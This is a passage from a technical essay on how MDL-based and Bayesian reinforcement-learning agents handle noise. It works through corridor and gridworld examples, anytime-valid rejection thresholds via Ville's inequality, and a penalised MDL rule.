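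Accepting a small risk of error solves the problem in this case. Suppose the agent waits 20 steps on tile 1 and rejects $\nu_1$ if fewer than 10 of them give a reward. The agent then has a 0.4% chance of wrongly rejecting $\nu_1$ if the dispenser is on tile 1, and about a one in 100 million chance of wrongly keeping it if the dispenser isn't there.

### Why a Bayesian mixture does not get stuck this way

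A Bayes-optimal agent never has to decide that a model is refuted, because each model affects its plan only in proportion to its weight. In the first noisy corridor, with equal prior weights, one unrewarded step on tile 1 leaves $\nu_1$ with a quarter of the weight of each other model. Stepping onto tile 2 then offers four times the chance of an immediate reward, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent leaves tile 1. The model $\nu_1$ stays in the mixture forever, but with almost no influence. The mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so it never gives probability 0 to an event with positive true probability, even if that event is a set of infinite sequences. Hutter cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showing that, under this condition, the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones with probability 1. For an agent, this convergence is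 guaranteed only under the policy it follows, so a Bayes-optimal agent can still explore too little.

### Deterministic models in a noisy world

An agent that admits only deterministic models can use strict falsification, because a single wrong prediction refutes such a model. In a noisy world, however, the agent drops good models as well as bad ones.

Suppose the dispenser is on tile 4 with $\theta = 0.75$, the other tiles never pay, and all five models have $\theta = 1$. The agent correctly rejects $\nu_1$, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_3$ and arrives on tile 4. With probability 0.25, the first step there doesn't pay, and the agent drops $\nu_4$ even though it has the right position. The probability that $\nu_4$ survives ten steps on tile 4 is $0.75^{10}$, or less than 6%.

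Weaker noise only delays elimination. If a model predicts each percept correctly with probability 0.95, it survives 100 steps with probability $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%, and its first error comes at step 20 on average. Hutter's limit on the number of errors made under elimination doesn't apply, because it assumes that some model in the list never errs.

In a finite class, experience eventually refutes every model. The strict agent then has no model to act on, so its rule does not specify an action. A Bayesian mixture over the same class also fails, because it gives the latest percept probability 0 and Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero.

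A rich enough class of models always contains a deterministic one that fits the history so far. This model may be a good rule plus a list of the steps at which the rule failed. With 5% noise, the list takes about 0.29 bits per step, or roughly 290 bits after 1,000 steps and 290,000 after a million. A much shorter description is unlikely to exist, because there are too few short programs to cover all the patterns of exceptions that noise can produce. The agent must therefore adopt ever longer models, and the extra length only records past noise, which doesn't help predict the next exception.

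At best, each new model lists the past exceptions and predicts no more. The agent then follows a sensible rule most of the time, but it still cannot represent risk. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.8, while lever B gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. A model that lists every failure of B as a past exception predicts that the next pull of B is certain to give 1. The agent therefore keeps pulling B and averages 0.75 per step, although A would give it 0.8.

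At worst, the shortest program that fits the past continues differently from the true sequence. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) analyzes a predictor that relies on the single shortest program. It chooses the next symbol so that the data so far, extended by that symbol, have the shortest possible program. Its losses converge to the lowest possible on computable deterministic sequences, but not necessarily on random ones, where it can fail with positive probability. Hutter does not suggest that it fails on sequences that occur in practice, and thinks that modest extra assumptions might be enough to guarantee good predictions.

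Solomonoff's prior uses the same deterministic programs but averages over all that fit the data, giving shorter ones more weight. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source, random or not. The total expected squared error over all time is at most about 0.69 times the complexity of the source in bits, plus a constant. The average works because many programs fit the same noisy past but continue it differently, so the weight behind each continuation can approach its true probability. A single deterministic program has only one continuation, so it cannot represent a probability between 0 and 1.

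## The gridworld experiments

In theory, a strict MDL agent can do well in a deterministic world and get stuck in a noisy one. Aslanides tested both cases in AIXIjs, a JavaScript program that runs universal agents in a web browser, and reported the results in the 2016 thesis. The 2017 survey by Aslanides and colleagues reports only the deterministic case. Before this work, researchers had studied the variants of AIXI only by proving theorems about their long-run behaviour.

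### The maze and the models

The maze is a 10 by 10 grid in which some tiles are walls. The agent starts in the top left corner, on tile (0,0). At each time step, or cycle, it moves one tile in any of the four directions or stays where it is. It observes only which neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile and gives a reward of 100 with probability $\theta$ per cycle. An empty tile gives a reward of −1, as does the dispenser when it doesn't give 100.

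The survey gives a penalty of −10 for walking into a wall, while the thesis implies −5. The difference hardly matters, because the agent knows where the walls are. The rewards fall outside the range from 0 to 1 used so far, but rescaling them would not change which policy is best.

The agent also knows $\theta$ and its own starting position, so it only has to learn the dispenser's location. The program builds the model class by going through the grid row by row and adding one model for each non-wall tile, with the dispenser on that tile. All the models predict the same observations, so the agent can tell them apart only by rewards.

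Since the models are about equally complex, the MDL agent tries them in the order the program creates them, which is row by row (row-major order). The thesis presents this as using closeness to the start in place of simplicity, but the order only roughly follows closeness. In a grid without walls, the tile directly below the start is one step away but comes eleventh, just after the tile at the far end of the top row, which is nine steps away.

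Exact planning would take too long, so the agents use Monte Carlo tree search. Before each action, the program simulates 600 possible futures, each six steps long. It favors actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried, then takes the action with the best average result. The discount factor is 0.99, so rewards after the sixth step, which the simulations leave out, carry 94% of the total weight. Aslanides used these settings for most experiments and averaged the results over 50 runs in the same maze, each typically 200 cycles long.

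### Two hundred cycles in the corner

In the noisy experiment, $\theta$ is 0.75. As in the noisy corridor, the first model places the dispenser on the starting tile, so the agent stays there for the whole simulation. It receives −1 every cycle, while an agent standing on the real dispenser would average 74.75.

The first model gives each unpaid cycle probability 0.25. After 200 of them, its likelihood is

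$$0.25^{200} = 2^{-400} \approx 4\times 10^{-121},$$

which is still positive. On the website for the program, Aslanides calls the requirement of exactly zero probability "too strict". The thesis remarks, in a discussion of Thompson sampling, that four unpaid cycles are enough to make an observer more than 99% sure that a tile has no dispenser.

The thesis gives $(1-\theta)^t$ as the agent's posterior weight on the first model, but this is the model's likelihood. It would make the weight 1 at the start, as if the agent were certain. With $n$ models of equal prior weight, Bayes' rule gives

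$$w_0(t) = \frac{(1-\theta)^t}{(1-\theta)^t + n - 1},$$

because each of the other $n-1$ models gives every unpaid cycle on tile (0,0) probability 1. The weight starts at $1/n$. If $n$ were 100, the most that the grid allows, it would be about $4\times10^{-123}$ after 200 cycles. The correction does not affect the experiment's outcome, because both expressions shrink by a factor of about four per cycle and neither reaches 0.

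Averaging over 50 runs adds little evidence because the agent's rule already implies that it will stay on tile (0,0) unless planner errors carry it all the way to the dispenser. The experiment confirms that the program behaves as the theory predicts, and shows how much reward the agent can lose by following the rule in an ordinary maze that nobody designed to defeat it.

### Escape by rounding

JavaScript stores numbers in 64 bits, so rounding would free this agent after about 540 unrewarded cycles, as in the noisy corridor. That is more than two and a half times the length of the experiment.

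This rounding is an accidental form of falsification, in which the agent rejects a model once its probability falls below a threshold set by the number format. With 32-bit numbers, whose smallest positive value is $2^{-149}$, the same agent would leave tile (0,0) after about 75 cycles, well within the simulation. With 64-bit numbers, if the true model were fiftieth in the order, the agent would need roughly 26,000 cycles to reach it, unless it happened to cross the dispenser earlier and receive a reward.

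Rounding can also make the agent reject the true model. The pseudocode in the thesis drops a model when the probability of the whole history under that model is zero. On the real dispenser, the history's probability under the true model also shrinks, by an average of 0.81 bits per cycle. After about 1,300 cycles, this probability too would round to zero, and the agent would drop the true model. Testing the normalised weight instead avoids this error, because the true model's weight approaches 1 as the weights of the others vanish.

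### Without noise

In the other experiment, Aslanides set $\theta$ to 1 and compared the MDL agent with a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over locations. The MDL agent received clearly more reward on average. It searched the tiles near the start in order, while the Bayesian agent explored most of them and then moved deeper into the maze.

The location of the dispenser favoured the MDL agent. According to the thesis, one of the "simplest" models happened to be true, so the agent had few false models to refute. The dispenser also seems to have been close to the start, because an agent that knew the true environment found it reliably with a planning horizon of six steps. That would be difficult if the dispenser were much further away.

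The agents also began with different assumptions. The MDL agent's ordering of models acted as a prior that favoured the top of the maze, whereas the Bayesian agent considered every tile equally likely. Aslanides suggests AIXI would combine the benefits of both agents, because its prior favours simple environments. But the thesis also describes these models as about equally complex, so AIXI's prior would not reliably favour tiles near the start either.

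The short planning horizon also hurt the Bayesian agent, which did worse without noise than with it. Aslanides and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of possible rewards nearby. Without noise, one visit is enough to rule out a tile, so once the agent has cleared every tile within six steps, all its simulated futures look equally bad and nothing directs it towards the unexplored part of the maze. With noise, a visited tile keeps some of its weight, so the simulated futures still include possible rewards nearby.

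If that result holds on average over dispenser positions, it must come from the planner. With exact planning, a Bayesian agent in the noise-free maze could follow its policy for the noisy maze by pretending that a quarter of the rewards had not arrived. It would then collect at least as much reward as it does in the noisy maze.

The MDL agent's planner has an easier task, because it simulates one model at a time and can use all 600 samples on it. The Bayesian agent's planner draws a model at random for each simulation, so each possible dispenser location gets only a few samples. However, if the MDL agent's current model places the dispenser beyond the planning horizon of six steps, the planner finds no reward to walk towards. The same happens if the model places the dispenser on an empty tile completely enclosed by walls. The procedure printed in the thesis does not exclude such tiles, so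 a model of this kind could leave the agent wandering at random even without noise.

In the noisy maze, this software's Bayesian agent earned less than two agents that seek improbable percepts and ignore reward, and the result remains unexplained. Those two agents stay on the dispenser once they find it, because it is the only source of randomness, but Aslanides had still expected the Bayesian agent to earn more. Raising the Bayesian agent's planning budget to 2,000 samples gave a similar result. Aslanides considered a bug implausible but could not rule one out, so outperforming this Bayesian agent is weak evidence that the MDL agent performs well.

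### A fairer comparison

A fair test would give both agents the same beliefs. For example, the Bayesian agent could weight the $i$-th model in the same row-by-row order in proportion to $1/i^2$. The test would draw the dispenser's location from those weights many times, and both planners would look far enough ahead to reach any tile.

Many locations are necessary because the Bayes-optimal policy maximises an average. At the start, the value of a policy $\pi$ in the mixture is

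$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

With exact planning, no agent can beat the Bayes-optimal one on this average, but another agent can beat it in particular environments. The five-tile corridor shows how misleading a single environment can be. Take the earlier case in which $\nu_5$ is the simplest model and has weight 0.24, the other four models have weight 0.19 each, $\theta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The MDL agent heads straight for tile 5, while the Bayes-optimal agent checks tile 1 first. With exact planning, their values are:

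| Dispenser on | MDL agent | Bayes-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tile 1 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Tile 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Tile 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Tile 4 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Tile 5 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The MDL agent does better in four of the five dispenser positions, but its average is lower because it loses so much when the dispenser is on tile 1. If the experiment had placed the dispenser only on tile 5, where the simplest model has it, the MDL agent would have done better overall.

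The MDL agent has an advantage in computing time because it plans with a single model, and planning with a mixture of $n$ models can take $n$ times as long. Thompson sampling also plans with a single model. When Aslanides and colleagues gave it and the Bayesian agent the same 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, the Bayesian agent's lead shrank. A comparison at equal time would probably help the MDL agent too, but they did not run one.

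### No test of the penalised agent

These experiments don't show whether an MDL agent that also weighs how well a model fits the data would escape the corner. The thesis lists this penalised version among features still to be added. The survey tests an MDL agent only in the noise-free maze, where the strict and penalised rules make the same choices. It describes that setting as "effectively, $\lambda=0$", where $\lambda$ is the weight of the data in the penalised rule. Taken literally, $\lambda=0$ would remove the data from the rule, so the agent would keep its first model even after the data refuted it, unlike the agent the survey describes.

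There appears to be no published run of the penalised MDL agent under noise. The code description in Aslanides's public repository lists one MDL agent and doesn't mention a penalised version. As of March 2025, the repository had not changed since July 2020. A later copy of the program adds the exploring agent Inq, but its instructions for reproducing the Inq experiments cover only comparisons with BayesExp and Thompson sampling.

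## Rejecting models that have become too improbable

One repair is to treat extreme improbability as refutation. Philosophers of science discussed this idea long before MDL agents, because scientists regularly reject probabilistic hypotheses that no observation contradicts. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, considers a supposedly fair coin that lands the same way on every toss. In practice, anyone would stop believing the coin is fair, even though a fair coin has a positive probability of producing any finite run of tosses. This was a problem for Popper because he had made falsifiability the criterion for a scientific hypothesis.

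Popper's answer was a "methodological decision" by scientists to treat highly improbable events as if the hypothesis prohibited them. Without it, chance could explain anything. If particles moved purely at random, a long enough history would almost certainly contain a period in which they happened to move as the law of gravity requires, and we might be living in it. The strict MDL agent relies on chance in the same way when it waits on tile 1 of the noisy corridor and treats every missing reward as bad luck.

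Popper asked, "Where are we to draw the line?" but declined to name a number. He argued that a physicist collects so much data that moving the line by a factor of ten barely changes which results count as refutations. He also required a deviation to be reproducible, since a single freak result might be an error of observation.

### Improbable compared with what?

The simplest version of the rule rejects a hypothesis whenever the observed event has a low probability under it. The philosopher Donald Gillies, who traces this version to d'Alembert and Buffon, gives a fatal objection. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the most probable number of heads is 500,000, but its probability is only 0.0008, so the rule would reject fairness even on the result that fits it best. Recording the result of each trial, rather than only the total, makes even the most probable outcome less likely. If an agent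 spends 20 steps on a dispenser with $\theta = 0.75$, the most probable record is a reward at every step, which has a probability of 0.3%.

Gillies's own falsifying rule, published in 1971, applies to a summary of the data, such as the number of heads. The tester chooses in advance a range of values that is improbable as a whole, and a result in that range falsifies the hypothesis. For the million tosses, the range might be all totals more than 2,000 away from 500,000. These totals have a combined probability of about 1 in 16,000, and each is far less probable than exactly 500,000 heads. Popper welcomed the article in a 1972 addendum to the book.

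Whether a model is rejected can still depend on how the data are summarized. Suppose the coin gives 500,000 heads in a row and then 500,000 tails. The number of heads fits a fair coin perfectly, but the number of switches between heads and tails does not, since there is only one and a fair coin would give about half a million. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) credits Jerzy Neyman and Michael Redhead with this kind of objection, and notes that rival conventions may even disagree about every possible sample.

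Counting heads makes sense if the alternative is a biased coin, and counting switches makes sense if the alternative is a coin whose tosses depend on one another. Neyman and Egon Pearson therefore chose the falsifying event by asking what would be probable if the hypothesis were false. Gillies objected that this method restricts the alternatives artificially. His objection is weaker for an MDL agent, because its model class already lists the alternatives.

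However, the agent must not pick its alternative after seeing the data. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which someone shuffles a deck of cards and draws the ace of diamonds. This draw is 52 times as probable with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds as with a normal deck. Whatever card is drawn, the same is true of a trick deck containing only that card. Royall accepted that the draw is real evidence for the trick deck, but thought a sensible person's prior beliefs would outweigh that evidence.

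Fixing the weights in advance removes the difficulty. If each of the 52 possible trick decks gets weight 1/52, their mixture gives every card probability 1/52, as a normal deck does, so drawing a card is not evidence for or against a trick deck. An agent with a rich model class faces a similar problem, because some model in the class may encode the agent's whole history. In the mixture $\xi$, that model counts only in proportion to its small prior weight.

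### Why a fixed cut-off fails

An agent that rejects every model whose current weight is below a fixed threshold may reject the true model before receiving its first percept. Weights sum to 1, so if the threshold is 0.01, at most 100 models can start at or above it, and the agent would reject all the others immediately. With prior weights proportional to $1/i^2$ on an infinite list, only the first seven models would survive, so the agent would reject the true model if it were eighth or later.

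In a noisy environment, a fixed cut-off on the likelihood $\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})$ would eventually reject every model, including the true one, just as numerical rounding could in the maze.

Repeated testing is a further problem, because a conventional test with a 1% error rate has that rate only for a sample size fixed in advance, and an agent checks its model at every step. An agent that runs such a test on a fair coin after every toss will eventually reject fairness with probability 1. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings against this practice back to the 1940s. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

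### A rule that holds at every step

A better rule compares each model with the mixture. The agent chooses a small number $\alpha$ and rejects $\nu$ as soon as

$$\frac{\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the model's prior weight divided by its current weight. The agent therefore rejects $\nu$ when its weight has fallen to $\alpha$ times its prior weight, so a model is not rejected merely for having a low prior weight. If a percept occurs to which $\nu$ gave probability 0, the ratio becomes infinite and the agent rejects $\nu$ at once. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent would reject $\nu$ only in this case, and the rule would reduce to strict falsification.

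To see how often this rule rejects a true model, imagine a gambler who bets against $\nu$ in a casino whose prices are fair if $\nu$ is true. A ticket that pays 1 if percept $e$ comes next costs $\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets all of it at every step, spending a fraction $\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ on tickets for each possible percept $e$. When $e$ occurs, the gambler's money is multiplied by $\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)/\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. After $t$ steps, the gambler's money equals the ratio in the agent's rule.

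If $\nu$ is true, the average of this factor is

$$\sum_{e\,:\,\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)>0}\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)} \le 1,$$

because the terms $\nu$ cancel and the probabilities $\xi$ sum to at most 1. The gambler cannot expect to gain at any step. Now suppose the gambler stops on first reaching $1/\alpha$. The average final holding is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability $p$, the average is at least $p/\alpha$, so $p \le \alpha$. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

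$$P_\nu\Big(\sup_t \frac{\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha.$$

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. Likewise, the chance that the agent rejects the true model at any point in its life is at most $\alpha$, however many models are in the class.

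Statisticians call the gambler's holdings a test martingale, and their value when the gambler stops is an e-value. Ramdas and colleagues show that these measures of evidence remain valid however often the tester looks. They warn against "betting the farm", which means staking nothing on a percept that may occur. If that percept occurs, the gambler's money falls to zero and stays there, however strong the later evidence is. The mixture avoids this because it includes $\nu$ itself, so the ratio is always at least $w(\nu)$.

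According to *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), Ville's inequality does not entitle a tester to change the later experiment or the test martingale. An agent can still choose its actions as it goes, because each model gives probabilities for the percepts after every possible action, and the prior fixes the gambler's bets for all of them in advance. The bets are fair or unfavourable whatever the agent does, so Ville's inequality still holds even for a policy that reacts to the test. The agent would lose this protection if it revised its prior weights after seeing the data.

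### The noisy corridor with a threshold

Take the corridor with the dispenser on tile 4, $\theta = 0.75$, no payments on other tiles and equal prior weights. After $t$ unpaid steps on tile 1, $\nu_1$ has likelihood $4^{-t}$ and the other four models have likelihood 1. The ratio for $\nu_1$ is

$$\frac{\xi}{\nu_1} = \frac{4 + 4^{-t}}{5\cdot 4^{-t}} = 0.8\cdot 4^t + 0.2.$$

This ratio is 51.4 after three steps and 205 after four, so an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ rejects $\nu_1$ after four unpaid steps. Rejection takes 11 steps if $\alpha$ is one in a million and 16 if it is one in a billion. Each further step multiplies the ratio by about four, so the wait grows only with $\log(1/\alpha)$, and Popper's physicist had little reason to worry about exactly where to set the threshold.

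With $\alpha = 0.01$, the agent also spends four steps without reward on tile 2 and four on tile 3. It reaches the dispenser at step 13, compared with step 4 in the corridor without noise. The first reward there rules out all the other models, and the agent stays. Aslanides found that the strict agent never left its first tile during 200 cycles in a maze. In that maze, this rule would reject the first model after four cycles.

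The rule also works when the tiles without the dispenser give a reward with probability 0.05. At 1.63 bits of evidence per step on tile 1, the agent needs about 5 steps on average to reject $\nu_1$ at $\alpha = 0.01$, and about 13 at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$. Bursts of random exploration also become useful, because the ratio accumulates evidence from one burst to the next.

In a large class, the wait also depends on the prior weight of the true environment. Since $\xi$ is at least $w(\mu)$ times $\mu$, the agent rejects $\nu$ no later than when

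$$\log_2\frac{\mu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})} \ge \log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu)} + \log_2\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The uniform model introduced earlier gives each of 16 percepts probability 1/16 whatever happens. If the true environment is deterministic, every step gives 4 bits of evidence against this model. If the true environment also has prior weight $2^{-40}$, the agent needs at most $40 + 6.6$ bits to reject the uniform model at $\alpha = 0.01$, so it does so within 12 steps.

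### How large the risk really is

The probability of rejecting the true model is often well below the limit $\alpha$. In the corridor with $\alpha = 0.01$, the agent rejects the true model $\nu_4$ only if the dispenser fails five times in a row after the agent arrives, which has probability $1/1024$, or about 0.1%.

de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, give an exact account of this difference. They divide the gambler's original 1 unit into four parts. If $\nu_4$ is true, the parts in this corridor are:

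| Part of the gambler's 1 unit | Average amount |
|---|---|
| The threshold times the chance of reaching it ($100 \times 1/1024$) | 0.10 |
| Money above the threshold on reaching it | 0.10 |
| Money lost on bets that were unfavourable on average | 0.60 |
| Money left when the gambler never reaches the threshold | 0.20 |

Most of the money goes on the first three tiles, where the mixture bets on rewards that are impossible under $\nu_4$. The gambler also overshoots, because the ratio jumps from about 52 to 207 at the fifth failure. The last part exists because $\nu_4$ is in the mixture and the ratio cannot fall below its prior weight of 1/5. This fact alone tightens Ville's limit to

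$$\frac{1 - w(\nu)}{1/\alpha - w(\nu)} = \frac{0.8}{99.8} \approx 0.8\%.$$

When the actual risk is below $\alpha$, a lower threshold may be safe and speed up rejection. In one example, de la Peña and colleagues test a fair coin against one with a 60% chance of heads, allowing a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting fairness. The standard threshold of 20 detects the biased coin within 150 tosses 64% of the time. A threshold of 13.15 raises this to 71%, but the 5% limit then holds only for those 150 tosses, so an agent that acts forever cannot rely on it.

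They also find lower thresholds that remain valid however long the test runs. In a test on exponentially distributed waiting times, a threshold of 16 has a risk of exactly 5% and cuts the average number of observations needed to detect the alternative from 121 to 113. The reduction is small because the threshold affects this average only through its logarithm.

### Readmitting rejected models

With any positive $\alpha$, there can be a lasting chance that the agent has rejected the true model. In the corridor, an agent that has wrongly rejected $\nu_4$ goes to tile 5. After eight steps there without reward, it rejects $\nu_5$ too, and no model remains. The agent can also run out of models, with greater probability, if the true environment was never in the class, because $\alpha$ limits only the probability of rejecting a true model.

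The confidence sequences that Ramdas and colleagues describe suggest a remedy. At each step, such a sequence keeps every model whose ratio is currently below $1/\alpha$, even if the ratio was above that threshold earlier. The chance that the true model is ever missing is still at most $\alpha$. The agent also always has a model to act on. The prior weights and the current weights each sum to 1, so at least one model has a current weight no lower than its prior weight, which means a ratio of at most 1.

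But readmission can send the agent back to bad models. When it arrives on tile 4, the ratio for $\nu_1$ is 103. If the dispenser fails on that first step, which happens a quarter of the time, $\nu_4$ loses weight to the other models, and the ratio for $\nu_1$ falls to 65. The agent readmits $\nu_1$, the first model in its order, and walks back to tile 1. It finds nothing on the way, rejects the first three models again, and returns to the dispenser at step 19.

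A more cautious rule would readmit a model only when its weight has recovered to its prior value. The agent would then stay on tile 4 after a single failure. If five failures led it to reject $\nu_4$, it would spend four unrewarded steps on tile 5 before readmitting $\nu_1$, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_3$. On its way back to tile 1 it would cross tile 4, where it would have a 75% chance of a reward that would show which model is true. Under this rule, too, at least one model is always available.

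### Thresholds and optimism

No threshold helps in the two-lever example, because the agent never pulls the lever that $\nu_1$ is wrong about, and so the ratio stays at 1 forever. Rejecting improbable models corrects errors about what the agent observes, but it doesn't give a simplicity-ordered agent a reason to try other actions.

Sunehag and Hutter combine a threshold with optimism. Their agent for stochastic environments permanently drops a model $\nu$ once

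$$\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})}{\max_{\bar\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\bar\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})} < z,$$

where $z$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At every step, it acts optimally for the remaining model with the highest optimal value. It has to reconsider this choice each time, because under noise a model can stop being the most optimistic one without being dropped. In the corridor with $z = 0.01$, the agent drops $\nu_1$ after four unpaid steps.

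Sunehag and Hutter prove that if the class is finite and contains the true environment, then with probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$ the agent's value eventually comes within any given $\varepsilon > 0$ of the optimum and stays there. The proof applies the gambler's argument to each false model. For each one, the ratio $\nu/\mu$ reaches $1/z$ with probability at most $z$, so the chance that any of the $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ false models ever causes the true one to be dropped is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. If a false model is never dropped, the value it predicts for the agent's policy must converge to the true value. The agent always follows the policy with the highest predicted value under any surviving model. As long as the true model survives, that prediction is at least the true optimum, so the agent's actual value ends up close to the optimum.

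With $z = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees success with probability 0.96 for the five corridor models, but for 101 models the bound falls to 0. The bound weakens as models are added because the maximum in the denominator lets the agent pick the best-fitting rival after seeing the data, as Royall's card player did. A 99% guarantee for 100 models requires a $z$ of about 0.0001. In a maze with 100 possible dispenser positions, the agent would then need seven unrewarded steps to reject the first model. With the mixture and $\alpha = 0.01$, it needs only four, because the 99 other models all predict no reward on that tile and their weights add up.

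The mixture's limit on false rejections holds even for an infinite class, but the optimality theorem does not automatically hold there. Sunehag and Hutter extend it to some infinite classes that finitely many models can approximate to any desired accuracy, such as the class of all environments with a given number of fully visible states. In these classes, models arbitrarily close to the true one may fit the data slightly better, so an agent using only the threshold would probably reject the true model. Their agent therefore also keeps every model within a certain distance of a surviving one, and this distance shrinks as data accumulate. Unlike their result for deterministic classes, neither theorem limits how many steps the agent needs before it acts well.

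## Trading fit against simplicity: the penalised MDL agent

The penalised MDL agent needs no threshold for rejecting a model, because it compares all its models afresh at every step. Each model gets a score that adds its complexity to the weighted code length of the data. The agent picks the model with the lowest score and does what would be best if that model were true:

$$\sigma_t = \arg\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\Big[K(\nu) + \lambda\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(e_{<t}\parallel a_{<t})}\Big], \qquad \pi(h_{<t}) = \pi^*_{\sigma_t}(h_{<t})$$

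Aslanides and colleagues write the same rule by subtracting the sum of the percepts' log-probabilities. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off, with the agent accepting up to $\lambda$ extra bits of complexity for each bit that a model saves in encoding the percepts. A refuted model has an infinite score, so the agent never picks it. The agent can drop any other model and return to it later.

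With $\lambda = 1$, the score is the length of the two-part code. The model with the shortest code has the largest current weight under the prior $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so the agent acts on the most probable model, the maximum a posteriori estimate.

For other values of $\lambda$, the agent also picks the most probable model, but under a prior proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)/\lambda}$. This is because dividing every score by $\lambda$ turns the complexity term into $K(\nu)/\lambda$ without changing which score is lowest. With $\lambda = 1/2$, each extra bit of complexity divides a model's prior weight by four instead of two. As $\lambda$ grows, the prior flattens, and the agent comes closer to picking whichever model fits best.

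### Leaving tile 1

Take the corridor with the dispenser on tile 4, $\theta = 0.75$ and no payments on the other tiles. Let $K(\nu_i) = 2\log_2 i$, so the five models start with scores of 0, 2, 3.17, 4 and 4.64. Every unpaid step on tile $i$ adds $2\lambda$ to the score of $\nu_i$ and nothing to the others. Ties go to the simpler model, a convention that Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, also suggest. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent moves as follows:

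| Step | Model in use | Tile reached | $\nu_1$ | $\nu_2$ | $\nu_3$ | $\nu_4$ | $\nu_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 1 | $\nu_1$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 2 | $\nu_1$ | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 3 | $\nu_2$ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 4 | $\nu_3$ | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 5 | $\nu_1$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 6 | $\nu_1$ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
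| 7 | $\nu_4$ | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.17 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 8 | $\nu_4$ | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7.17 | 4 | 4.64 |

The agent leaves tile 1 after two steps without reward, whereas the strict agent would stay there forever. After step 4 it is next to the dispenser, but $\nu_1$, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_4$ are tied, so it walks back to tile 1 and tries it a third time. It reaches the dispenser at step 9, four steps earlier than the agent that rejected models at $\alpha = 0.01$. With probability 0.75 the dispenser gives a reward at once, which refutes the other four models and ends the search. If it doesn't, the score of $\nu_4$ rises to 6 and the agent tries tile 5. It then heads for tile 1 again and crosses the dispenser on the way.

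With $\lambda = 0.1$, an unrewarded step adds a penalty of only 0.2. The agent leaves tile 1 after eleven such steps, when the score of $\nu_1$ reaches 2.2 and exceeds that of $\nu_2$. One unrewarded step on tile 2 makes the scores equal again, and the agent turns back. It alternates between the two tiles for the next ten steps, then moves back and forth between tiles 1 and 3, and reaches the dispenser only at step 44.

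The rule also works in the corridor where every tile without the dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.05, and where the strict agent never leaves tile 1. With $\lambda = 1$, a step without a reward now adds about 1.93 bits more to the score of $\nu_1$ than to the other scores. Two such steps in a row, which happen with probability 0.90, outweigh the 2 bits by which $\nu_1$ is simpler than $\nu_2$, so the agent leaves tile 1.

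### Choosing λ

In the first of these corridors, the agent leaves tile 1 as soon as the number of unrewarded steps exceeds $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, that takes 1,001 steps. For any fixed history and finite class of models, a small enough $\lambda$ makes the agent pick the same model as the strict agent, because the penalty for poor fit is then smaller than any difference in complexity. But if $\lambda$ stays fixed while the evidence keeps growing, the penalty eventually outweighs the differences in complexity. Strict falsification is therefore the limit of the rule as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and no positive $\lambda$ reproduces it for an agent that acts forever.

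The survey's description of its noise-free maze as "effectively, $\lambda=0$" makes sense only as the limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0. The limit is unnecessary in a deterministic class, because every positive $\lambda$ gives the same choice.

A large $\lambda$ helps in the five-tile corridor. With any value above 2, the agent leaves each tile after one unrewarded step and reaches the dispenser at step 4, as it would without noise. In richer classes, a large $\lambda$ is dangerous because they contain models that memorise the past.

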